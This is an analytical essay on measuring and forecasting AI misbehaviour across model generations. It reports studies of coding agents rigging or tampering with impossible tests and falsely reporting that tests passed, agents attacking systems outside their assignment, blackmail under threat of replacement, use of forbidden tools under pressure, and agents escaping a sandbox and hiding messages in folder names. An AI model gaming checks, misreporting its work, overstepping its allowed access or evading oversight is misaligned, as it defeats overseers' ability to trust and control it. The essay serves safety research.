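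In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects and counted their attempts to find the existing answers. He ran the tasks in a sealed environment from which he had removed every copy of those answers. Nearly all of the models still searched for them, mostly on the harder tasks. Some searched the project's history for the later fix, and some searched the rest of the machine. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui's monitor flagged on only one task, for searches he considers ordinary engineering.

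Gui's categories are broad, and a programmer might look through a machine's installed libraries for innocent reasons. Still, his count detected the tendency in models that never succeeded, while counting stolen answers would have given zero for all nine.

### Equal skill and unequal cheating

Thaman's results show that capability doesn't determine how much models cheat, because models of similar skill cheated at different rates. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and o3 completed 87.9%, but Opus 4.5 never used a shortcut and o3 did so in 11.8% of cases. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and cheating, calculated from Thaman's figures, is only about 0.26, which is indistinguishable from no relationship with so few models.

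Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, V3 and R1-Zero, allow a closer comparison because they have the same architecture and initial training data. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero cheated more on all four kinds of task. Their success rates were much closer, at 77.8% for V3 and 81.2% for R1-Zero.

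Thaman calls this an observational comparison because the two training procedures differed in more than the use of reinforcement learning. It is still the best available evidence that a developer can greatly increase a model's cheating without making it much more skilled. It also fits OpenAI's discovery that its training had rewarded agents for probing outside their limits.

More reinforcement learning does not always lead to more cheating, however. The cheating rate of Anthropic's models rose from 0.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then fell to zero for the two 4.5 models, as success rates rose from 82% to over 86%. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 6.8% for o1 and 11.8% for o3. Both companies were making their models more capable over this period, but only OpenAI's ended with a higher cheating rate.

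Gui's traces contain a small example of a rise between versions. On the ten tasks from two of his three projects, Kimi K2.7, a coding model from the Chinese company Moonshot, tried to find the answer on only one, where Gui regards searching as legitimate for every model. The later Kimi K3 made attempts on three of the other nine. Each model had only three runs per task, and Gui did not set out to rank models, so the difference could easily be noise.

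The choice of capability measure also affects the apparent trend. Pan and colleagues used network size, Zhao and colleagues used exam scores, and Gabor and colleagues used release dates and problems solved. Release date is a particularly poor substitute for capability here, because a newer model reflects whatever its developer learned from complaints about the last one. Cheating may therefore decline over time because the developer worked on the problem, rather than because more capable models cheat less.

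### How one sentence can stop the cheating

Small changes in a prompt's wording can alter how often a model cheats more than a change of model does. Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5 a set of impossible short coding problems with four different prompts. When told to implement the specification and pass all the tests without modifying them, GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time. When told to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, it cheated 1% of the time. With that same instruction, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. The instruction also helped much less on larger software projects, where GPT-5's rate fell only from 66% to 54%.

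Ozer and Nti found an even larger effect. They told the agents to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. In 240 attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, and they reported the faulty test in 238. Three other models in the main experiment cheated in 65% to 86% of attempts. Ozer and Nti then added a sentence saying that the specification took priority and that the agent should leave a contradictory test failing and explain why. With that sentence added, none of the seven models cheated in 280 more attempts.

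The experiment may partly measure how models interpret contradictory instructions, in which case "cheating" could be too strong a word. A contractor told that payment depends on passing every test might also make them pass, but one acting in good faith would mention the contradiction. Among the attempts in which each model cheated, GPT-5.6 Sol clearly explained the contradiction in only 19 of 103, Gemini 3.6 Flash in none of 120, and Kimi K3 in 70 of 83.

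In 97% of the attempts that involved cheating, two AI judges agreed that the agent's written reasoning recognised the contradiction. So these models generally understood what the specification required, and greater understanding alone would not have changed what they did. Dispositions may weaken as models understand people better, but only if training makes the models act on what they understand.

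A model's answers to questions about shortcuts are also a poor guide to its behavior. In a separate questionnaire, Ozer and Nti described 200 workplace dilemmas to each model. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut every time, but cheated in 86% of the coding attempts. A developer who relied on the questionnaire would have rated GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models as equal.

The Claude models did not cheat in any of 240 attempts, which is an impressive but limited result. If the attempts had been independent, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the cheating rate at about 1.25%, but the researchers reused the same 20 tasks. Those tasks were also all short, and Thaman's results suggest that harder work might bring out a tendency that easy work does not.

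### Fewer flags and more attacks

Two careful measurements of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, point in opposite directions. OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to take actions such as making unauthorised transactions or bypassing controls in browsing and office work.

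On 28 September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from simulations in which Astra attacked software projects outside its assignment more often than earlier OpenAI models did, although nobody had asked it to. The Next Web reported that, with OpenAI's filters for dangerous hacking requests switched off, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%.

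AISI's tests of Astra were very different from OpenAI's coding tasks. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, AISI used difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and the model appeared to have internet access by accident. Other AI models simulated the results of every action, so nothing real was at risk. OpenAI's tasks presumably included far fewer cases in which an agent was stuck and had an apparent way out. Astra could therefore be better behaved in ordinary work and worse in a hard, adversarial task, and a firm would need to know which of these its own work resembles.

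Part of the increase in completed attacks may also come from skill. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates of 59% for Astra and 27% for Sol on a set of long hacking scenarios. If the two models had started attacks equally often, and AISI's scenarios were about as hard as Irregular's, Astra would have completed a little over twice as many as Sol. The reported figures differ by a factor of about 4.6, so Astra probably did start more attacks. But we can't be sure from completed attacks alone, because a modest improvement at each step can compound into a large one over a long attack. Even if Astra made half as many attempts as Sol, Irregular's success rates would give it about 9% more successes.

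An accident at AISI complicates the comparison between developers. In August 2026, the institute discovered that agents in some of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations. It reviewed 122 runs and found 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

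The model that cheated in 86% of impossible coding tasks went out of bounds in about 3% of its runs here, while Mythos 5, from the developer whose models cheated least on the coding tasks, did so in about 21%. The runs may have differed in difficulty, and Mythos 5 is not one of the Claude models that Ozer and Nti tested. But the reversal is a good reason not to treat "cheating" or "rule-breaking" as a single disposition that a developer either has or hasn't removed. Rigging a test and attacking an outsider are different behaviours with different triggers, and training against one may do little to prevent the other.

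### Persistence over long tasks

Goal persistence is harder to track across successive models because it shows up over hours of work and researchers disagree about what would count as losing it. An agent may keep its goal but change its methods, slowly replace its goal with another (*goal drift*), or behave so inconsistently that it has no stable goal.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied inconsistency. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts:

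*error = bias² + variance*

A model's error can be divided into bias, which repeats from one run to the next, and variance, which changes between runs. A model that keeps choosing the same wrong answer, for example, is showing bias. The model's *error-incoherence* is the share of its error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when the model always fails in the same way, to 1, when its failures follow no pattern.

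Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on exam questions, software repairs and questions about safety. In every setting, the models' errors became less consistent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions, even when comparing short and long runs on the same question. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

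Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. If they are right, a persistent disposition might fade on long tasks, because the agent would stop acting coherently before it did much damage.

There are reasons to doubt that the incoherence measure, which is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can support this conclusion. Suppose a model passes a software test 90% of the time. Its 10% error consists of 1 percentage point of squared bias and 9 of variance, so its incoherence is 0.9. A model that passes the same test 10% of the time has a 90% error, consisting of 81 points of squared bias and 9 of variance, so its incoherence is 0.1. On a single pass-or-fail test, incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model becomes more "incoherent" as it becomes more reliable. With many tests the relationship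 is looser, but a high score still doesn't mean that the model's behaviour is chaotic.

The measure also applies to outcomes, whereas persistence concerns what the agent is trying to do. If the office assistant guesses a password on Monday, searches old files on Tuesday and requests access from a colleague's account on Wednesday, its results will vary a great deal even though its disposition to get round the locked folder stays the same. The OpenAI agents that spent days in July 2026 trying to defeat a scorer used many methods, most of which failed, and did serious damage along the way.

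Hägele and colleagues argue that their results make research on reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important. They also found that giving models a larger reasoning budget reduced incoherence somewhat, as did combining several answers, so developers have ways to make models more consistent on long tasks.

Their measure doesn't detect goal drift either. Thirty agents that start with the same goal and all drift towards the same substitute would be perfectly consistent with one another. To detect drift, a researcher has to compare an agent's goals early and late in the same run. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well in long sessions, which suggests that such a comparison would find some change. But it matters what the agent forgets, because an agent that forgets its goal may stop being useful, while one that forgets a restriction and still pursues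 its goal is more dangerous than before.

Better evidence on persistence comes from what models do after they fail. Zhong and colleagues found that letting agents resubmit their work after a failed test raised the average cheating rate on one set of impossible software repairs from 33% to 38%. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, a prompt describing repeated failure and criticism raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86% among the three models in the main experiment that cheated at all. Ozer and Nti had not planned to analyse this effect separately. Their planned test combined it with the effect of a shutdown threat and was not significant after correction. Both results concern how a given model responds to failure, so they don't show whether stronger models respond more or less.

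### Resistance to being switched off

Resistance to shutdown is the most alarming form of persistence, and researchers have measured it in ways that capture different things. Some ask models about it, but the answers can vary. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, it gave a different response nearly every time. A researcher who asked only once could have reported, by chance, either that the model accepted being disconnected or that it objected.

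Some studies place models in fictional scenarios. Ozer and Nti cite a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which models in a simulated workplace took harmful actions, such as blackmail, when they faced replacement. This tests behaviour more directly than asking models questions does, but a model may also be continuing a dramatic plot that the researchers started.

In Ozer and Nti's own experiments, a threat of shutdown changed what a model said in a role but had no visible effect on what agents did. They asked models to imagine having human impulses, including a drive for self-preservation. In that role, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the shortcut in 25% of dilemmas without pressure and in 65% under the threat. When agents worked on real coding tasks, the cheating rate was 67% with the threat and 68% without it.

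The coding agents stopped cheating when the specification said that stopping took priority, but this doesn't show that agents would let someone switch them off, because cheating on a test would not have prevented a shutdown. A direct test would give an agent an unfinished task, notice of an imminent shutdown, and a way to prevent it. The researcher would also have to vary the instructions, since an agent that blocks the shutdown may be trying to finish its task rather than survive. The two motives would need different remedies. An agent that only wants to finish should stop resisting when the user says that stopping takes priority, much as the coding agents stopped cheating.

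### Where a trend is visible

Cheating on coding tests has a measurable trend only within Anthropic's models, which cheated more around Claude 3.7 Sonnet and much less afterwards. Several groups using different tasks have found the same decline. Carlini, an ImpossibleBench researcher, works for Anthropic, but the other groups appear to be independent. Anthropic's models became far more capable over the same period, so premise 4 is largely false for this disposition in these models, at least on tasks as short as the ones tested. The evidence that flattery has declined in Claude is less certain, covers a shorter period and comes mostly from Anthropic itself.

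OpenAI's models show no such decline in the outside studies. Their cheating rose from GPT-4o to o3 on Thaman's tasks and was still very common in GPT-5.6 Sol on Ozer and Nti's. The two sets of results shouldn't be read as a single trend, because the tasks and prompts differ. OpenAI's figures for Astra may mean its models are starting to improve, which outsiders could check by running Astra on the impossible tasks.

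The only evidence of a trend in unrequested attacks on outside systems is one comparison between successive models, in which the newer one did worse. No one has measured a trend in goal drift or resistance to shutdown, because the available results come from single models or from tests that measure something else.

A firm that replaces its assistant can't assume that the old attempt rate still applies, because the new rate could be higher or lower. If the developer's earlier models improved on the behaviours that researchers measured, the firm has some reason for optimism about those behaviours, but much less about behaviours that nobody measured or tasks longer and harder than the ones tested. The firm can check by giving both assistants the same blocked tasks, with the same instructions and access, and counting what each one tries.

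## Testing for a disposition before the capability arrives

Giving both assistants the same blocked tasks is a good check, but it can only be done once the new assistant exists. Developers would rather find the disposition earlier, while the model is too weak to do damage and there is still time to change how its successor is trained. One way to do this is to give the weak model the skill it lacks. If the novice assistant had a button that opened any locked folder, it wouldn't need to understand networks, and testers could see whether it pressed the button.

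Testing for a disposition before the model has the capability to act on it is the main reply to the claim that harm can arrive without warning. If testers give the model a button to press, they can count its attempts at actions it could not begin by itself.

### Lending a weak model dangerous tools

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) contains 979 scenarios of this kind in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and "self-proliferation", which covers AI systems that copy themselves, gather resources or take control of other agents. In each scenario, an agent has a job and two tools that can finish it, a safe one and one that uses a dangerous capability. The instructions name the dangerous tool, forbid its use and describe the damage it would do. Both tools are simulated, and the dangerous one needs no inputs, so even a small model can use it with a single command.

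The safe tool never works. The agent first collects the information the tool requires, then gets an error message attributing the failure to the system behind the tool, not to the agent's request. The agent can try again, give up or use the forbidden tool. After 12 turns, or as soon as the agent gives up, a message puts more pressure on it and a new round begins. There are 12 such messages, so a run can last 13 rounds and 156 turns. It stops early only if the agent uses the forbidden tool.

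Each run applies one of six kinds of pressure: deadlines, money, scarce resources, threats to the agent's position, offers of power, and weak oversight. In the deadline runs, the time left shrinks from more than six months to under an hour. The senders also rise in rank, from automated notices to executives and board members. Running every scenario with every kind of pressure gives 5,874 tests. A model's score is the share of tests in which it used the forbidden tool at least once, averaged over the four fields.

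| Model | First round only, no pressure | All rounds | All rounds, forbidden tool given a harmless name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
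| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash looked almost identical in the first round, but by the end Gemini 2.0 Flash had used the forbidden tool more than six times as often. A tester who ran only a short, low-pressure test would have rated them equal. The models also knew the rule. When Sehwag and colleagues asked whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered "no" over 99% of the time.

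Sehwag and colleagues attribute the rise to pressure, but later rounds also give the agent more chances. GPT-4o used the forbidden tool in 4.7% of first rounds. If it had kept that rate for 13 rounds, with no effect of pressure, it would have scored about 46%, which matches its actual score. The same calculation gives 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, half its actual score, so something made that model more likely to use the tool in later rounds. The cause could have been the messages or the repeated failure of the safe tool. Runs with neutral messages would help to separate the two.

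The paper also concludes that propensity is largely unrelated to general capability, because its correlation with a popular chatbot ranking was only about 0.10. But with 12 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. Greater capability doesn't guarantee a low propensity score, though, since Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked near the top of the chatbot ranking and had the highest propensity score.

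### What a simulated button can get wrong

Some test scenarios read like thrillers. For example, a safe tool keeps breaking, a forbidden one is available, and the board demands results within the hour. A language model continues text, so it may use the forbidden tool because it is playing a character who would do so in that story.

The harmless names are some evidence against this. In the cybersecurity tests, for example, the researchers renamed a tool for forcing "privilege escalation" as one for enabling direct access to logs, and left its function and the warnings unchanged. All 12 models then used the forbidden tools more. If they had mainly been following a dramatic plot, they should have used the tools more under the dramatic names. Sehwag and colleagues conclude, probably rightly, that much of the models' caution depends on alarming words. Role-play is also a weaker excuse than it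 sounds, because an office assistant can expose the payroll file while playing a part.

A more important limitation is that the scenarios label the forbidden route and put it next to the proper one. On a real network, an agent would have to find that route itself and might never see a warning. The benchmark could therefore overstate the danger from agents that would never have looked for another route, and understate it from agents that respect a clear prohibition but take any shortcut that isn't explicitly forbidden.

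Other tests suggest that this problem is serious. In Thaman's coding tasks, o3 used shortcuts far more often than GPT-4o. On PropensityBench, GPT-4o used the forbidden tool more than four times as often as o3. The two tests therefore give opposite answers about which model is safer. Both answers could be correct, since taking an unlabelled shortcut and breaking an explicit rule are different dispositions, but then a low score for one disposition is weak evidence about the other.

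A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is what "evaluation awareness" usually means. PropensityBench uses the phrase for a kind of pressure in which messages tell the agent that hardly anybody checks its actions. A model that recognises a test might behave better because it expects someone to read the transcript, or worse because it knows that the tool has no real effect. If later models recognise tests more often, their scores will change even if their behaviour in real use does not.

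The hardest problem is that testers can't simulate a hazardous plan for a weak model if neither they nor the model has thought of it. A more capable agent might, for example, repair the broken safe tool by attacking the server behind it. Testers can anticipate some hazards. The benchmark included 25 scenarios about undesirable coordination between agents, eight months before OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face. But a tool labelled as forbidden coordination would not have shown that agents would pass messages in folder names.

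### Questions that warned of cheating in advance

Researchers can also look for something that develops inside a model before it misbehaves. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model from Alibaba's Qwen family on programming problems. They rewarded it for passing a test program that had three loopholes. One loophole let the model return an object that tested as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeded. A second, complete test program, which didn't affect the reward, checked whether each solution worked. They counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the flawed tests and under 10% on the complete ones.

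Throughout training, the researchers showed the model the same set of finished solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether a limited test would accept it, and whether some trick could let it pass and still be wrong. Two other AI models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The overall score was the share of known hacks for which all three answers earned at least 4.

The model learned to answer the questions in that order. By the researchers' threshold, it could judge correctness after about 27 training steps, predict what the test would accept after 47, and explain the tricks after 103. It began hacking regularly, in at least a quarter of its solutions, around step 164. The overall score passed 35% around step 124, so the warning came about 40 steps before regular hacking.

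The notice was useful because it separated versions of the model that a count of hacking attempts would have grouped together. Among versions that were hacking less than 5% of the time, those with the lowest scores were still at about 5% twenty steps later, while those with the highest had reached 37%.

The comparison between sizes is less encouraging. Beigi and colleagues repeated the training with smaller Qwen models.

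| Model size | Overall score on the questions | Share of solutions that were hacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10% | 8% |
| 7 billion | 62% | 48% |
| 14 billion | 78% | 65% |

Frequent hacking appeared only in models that could reason about the test. A developer who had studied only the smallest model would have had little warning about the largest, whether they counted its hacks or asked it questions. The method gives warning only about the model being trained, so a developer has to repeat the questions as each new model trains. The 35% line has not yet predicted anything. The researchers picked it from curves they had already seen, and they call it descriptive.

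The score also measures what a model understands rather than what it is inclined to do, so a conscientious code reviewer would score very well. When the researchers began rewarding the 14-billion-parameter model for passing the complete tests, hacking fell from 40% to 3%, while its score on the questions stayed near 73%. When they brought back the flawed tests, regular hacking returned in 22 steps instead of 164. A tester who looked only at the 3% would not have known how quickly the improvement could reverse. It is less clear that the understanding caused the relapse, since this model had also practised hacking before.

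### When a task is going badly

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for a warning within a single run. They suspected that repeated failure puts a model into a state that makes cheating more likely, as a student may be tempted to cheat when an exam is going badly.

To find such a state, the researchers had three models write short stories about 50 ordinary tasks, such as tuning a piano or merging two versions of a program. The task went well in some stories and badly in others, but none involved cheating. The difference between a model's average internal activity on the two kinds of story gave a direction, which the researchers call "task badness". They then measured how far the model's activity leaned in that direction while it worked. The reading rose when they told a model that its fix had failed more times, up to about ten failures. It did not rise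 in the same way when they increased the length of the test run stated in the same message.

The signal worked fairly well in Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers compared 48 runs in which the model cheated on an impossible coding task from ImpossibleBench with 48 in which it didn't. Over the ten turns before the model first tampered with a test, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the total strength of the model's internal activity. It rose by only 0.2 percentage points in the runs without cheating. Given one run of each kind, choosing the one with the larger rise would identify the cheating run 77% of the time.

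However, cheating did not begin at any particular level of task badness. In 73% of the honest runs, task badness at some point reached the level at which the other runs cheated, so an alarm with a fixed threshold would often go off when no cheating had occurred.

The other two models behaved differently. Gemma-4-31B showed a smaller rise on the impossible coding tasks. In a second test, where it could copy a competitor's work, there was no gradual rise, and most runs that cheated did so after one rejection or none. The instructions in that test were ambiguous, so the model may not have treated copying as cheating. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was high in all the failing runs and did not distinguish cheating runs from honest failures.

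An internal alarm that works on one generation of a model may not work on the next. These three models are roughly similar in size, yet the same method gave a useful warning in one, a weaker warning in another and almost none in the third. A firm that tuned its alarm on the old assistant would have to test it again on the new one, using runs in which the new one cheats. The evidence is thin, with one or two tasks per model and only five cheating runs in one of the Qwen tests.

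Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also changed the state directly. When they subtracted some task badness from Qwen's activity on a task where it cheated 97% of the time, cheating fell to 39%, because the model kept trying honest fixes for longer. When they subtracted twice as much, cheating stopped, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed. Measuring only cheating would have missed these false reports. Even the smaller change was about ten times as large as the natural rise, so the state probably explains only part of the cheating that happens without intervention.

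### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

A disposition may be too rare to show up in testing at all. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, from 2025, offers a way to estimate how often such behaviour will occur once many people use a model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) starts from the *elicitation probability* of each query, which is the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour when someone sends it once. If *n* queries have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

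*1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)*

A few queries with unusually high probabilities often account for most of this risk. The method therefore measures how the highest probabilities grow as the sample gets larger, and extrapolates. With 1,000 test queries, it compares the top 1% with the top 0.1%, then forecasts the top 0.001%, which is about the worst query in 100,000.

In the simplest case, the highest probability rises by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If this tenfold rise continues, the worst in 100,000 will have a 1 in 1,000 chance. Evaluators can make this forecast without ever having seen the behaviour.

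*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses related statistics to estimate how likely a company is to receive a query above some level of risk. If *F* is the share of all queries at or below that level, the chance that at least one of *n* queries exceeds it is 1 − *F*ⁿ. If 1 query in 10,000 exceeds it, a tester who sends 1,000 queries has about a 10% chance of sending such a query, while a company that answers 100,000 is almost certain to receive one.

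In a trial with 7,725 queries, estimates from 30% of them reliably approximated the risk in the other 70%. This was a modest test, because the second set was only a little over twice as large as the first. The queries were 25 paraphrases each of 309 originals, so if versions of the same request fell on both sides of the split, forecasting was easier than it would be with new users. The 2025 method attempts a hundredfold extrapolation, and its developers acknowledge that the forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of test queries and that chance affects outcomes after release.

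Both methods forecast what one model will do with more queries, but not what a more capable model will do, because every probability in the formula describes the model that the testers measured. When the office assistant's reliability per step rises from 50% to 95%, the same habit does harm about 600 times as often. Testers could not calculate that increase from any amount of data about the old assistant's harms.

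Forecasting attempts instead of harms avoids this problem only while the attempt rate stays the same. To predict a change in that rate, testers would have to run the same queries on a series of models and extrapolate from the results, with only one data point per model.

### Sudden abilities and coarse scores

Whether testers can extend a trend from weaker models to stronger ones depends partly on whether abilities grow smoothly. Researchers call an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and it appears suddenly at a certain size or amount of computing power. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning as an example. If dangerous abilities emerge like this, results from weaker models may stay flat until the danger begins.

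In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that much of this suddenness comes from how researchers score models. Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. The arithmetic is the same as for the office assistant's ten-step route, so a plot of the score shows almost nothing and then a leap, while a plot of accuracy per digit shows steady progress. When they replotted reported leaps with smoother measures, most of the leaps disappeared. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), the three researchers accepted that some jumps could be genuine.

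If Schaeffer and his co-authors are mostly right, testers who score each step of the route separately can see the assistant's success rate on each step rise from 50% to 70% to 80%, and can estimate when it will start to complete whole routes.

Other researchers have found jumps that remain when the measure changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-examined two multiple-choice exams. Besides the share of correct answers, it measured the probability the model gave to the correct choice and how far all its probabilities were from the truth. All three measures improved suddenly once the model's error in predicting its training text fell below a certain point. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists arithmetic and translation tasks on which smoother measures did not remove the jump.

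*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models trained from different random starting points to add numbers. Even on a continuous measure of performance, the models fell into clusters of good and bad performers. The average performance of many such models might rise smoothly with size, but a developer who trains only one very large model could find that it has an ability the previous model lacked by chance.

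Harm often has a real threshold, whoever is right about measurement. An assistant that has worked out nine characters of a ten-character password can't open the folder. The coarse score is the right one for the people on the payroll, because their salaries are either exposed or not. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task, not only about the mathematics of the score.

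Underlying progress can therefore be smooth even when the harm appears suddenly. Measuring that progress helps testers predict the harm, but only if they know the steps that lead to it. They can score progress towards an administrator's password because they know how people steal passwords. If nobody has thought of a route, testers have no steps to score and may see no sign of the harm until it has happened.

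### Tests built from real failures

Testers who can't anticipate the next failure can still test for those they have already seen. After its long-running internal model got out of its sandbox in the first half of 2026, OpenAI turned the failures it had observed into new tests. OpenAI reports that improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour when staff used the model again. This result is valuable because few tests predict behaviour in real use, but the company gave no figures for it.

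OpenAI built another test of this kind after the attack on Hugging Face. In that test, its production set-up could cut infrastructure compromise more than a hundredfold. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and its report attributes the result to the ChatGPT set-up in one place and to Codex, its coding product, in another. It is also unclear from the wording whether a hundredfold drop is typical or the best case. The figure does not apply to research runs without the production instructions, such as the one that led to the attack.

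Even a reliable hundredfold drop might not have prevented the attack. About 700 agents took part. If only a hundredth as many had been willing, there would still have been seven, and it took only one to find the way into Hugging Face's servers, which others then copied. The comparison is rough because agents also led one another to join, and with fewer of them the attack might never have started. But when agents share what they find, harm does not fall in proportion to the number of attempts.

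A test built from a past failure can miss a slightly different one. A test that looked only for notes in files, where agents left them in May, would have missed the notes they put in folder names in July. Replaying an old failure is also uncertain, because OpenAI could not perfectly reconstruct the situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, and the model might by chance act differently the second time. If the bad action didn't recur, the new safeguards might have worked, or the model might not have tried it.

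The most awkward limit is that a company may test and protect one setting while the next failure happens in another. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI announced that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored staff access to the long-running model. The same day, it traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. The announcement may well have been accurate, because those safeguards did not cover the research evaluations in which the agents were running.

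OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour, and that companies should also release models to a few users first, watch them closely and be ready to stop. Since the incident, it has planned to test models throughout training, including models it never intends to release, and to run audits that search for new kinds of misbehaviour. The plan to test unreleased models is the more important change, because one of them caused most of the damage in July.

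### Whether the failures that matter will show up early

Researchers disagree about how much this testing can teach. In a 2022 essay, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano responds to arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano agrees that people may get only one chance with an AI system powerful enough to take over, but he thinks they can learn how to succeed from earlier experiments and failures. He expects weaker systems to reveal many of the same problems while mistakes are still survivable.

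Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue the opposing case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide the future into the time before an AI could defeat humanity and the time after. Engineers can gather evidence only in the first period, but their methods have to work in the second. Tests can't reproduce the second period, because an AI in a test doesn't really have the option of winning. Simulating that option doesn't make a weak model more capable, and a strong model may realise that the option is fake.

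Both sides expect weak systems to misbehave, so a list of minor incidents does little to settle their disagreement. They disagree about whether remedies will keep working as models become more capable. If Christiano is right, later failures should mostly resemble earlier ones, and a remedy developed on one generation of models should usually still help with the next, perhaps after some changes. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, remedies should appear to work on the cases that inspired them and then fail when a model gains a new kind of option, and the largest failure should come when that option is to escape human control permanently.

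Both sides can point to evidence from 2026. OpenAI's agents gave clear warnings in May and June, as Christiano would expect, and the company had the chance to act on them. The agents soon got past the repaired server by another route, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares only weakly, because the repair was a security patch and not a method for changing what agents try to do. The decline in cheating among Anthropic's models is better evidence about such methods, and it favours Christiano, at least for short coding tasks. The model that stopped hacking under better tests and relapsed within 22 steps is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

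The central prediction is about a situation nobody can safely create, so critics can fairly complain that no result from a weaker system could refute it. But researchers could test a smaller version. They could develop a remedy on one model, write down how often they expect a more capable successor to attempt the forbidden action, and then give the successor a kind of access the first model never had, inside a sealed copy of a computer network. If such forecasts held up over several generations and several new kinds of access, it would become harder to maintain that the last step will be different. If the forecasts kept failing at each new kind of access, developers would have good reason to expect the same at the step they can't repeat.
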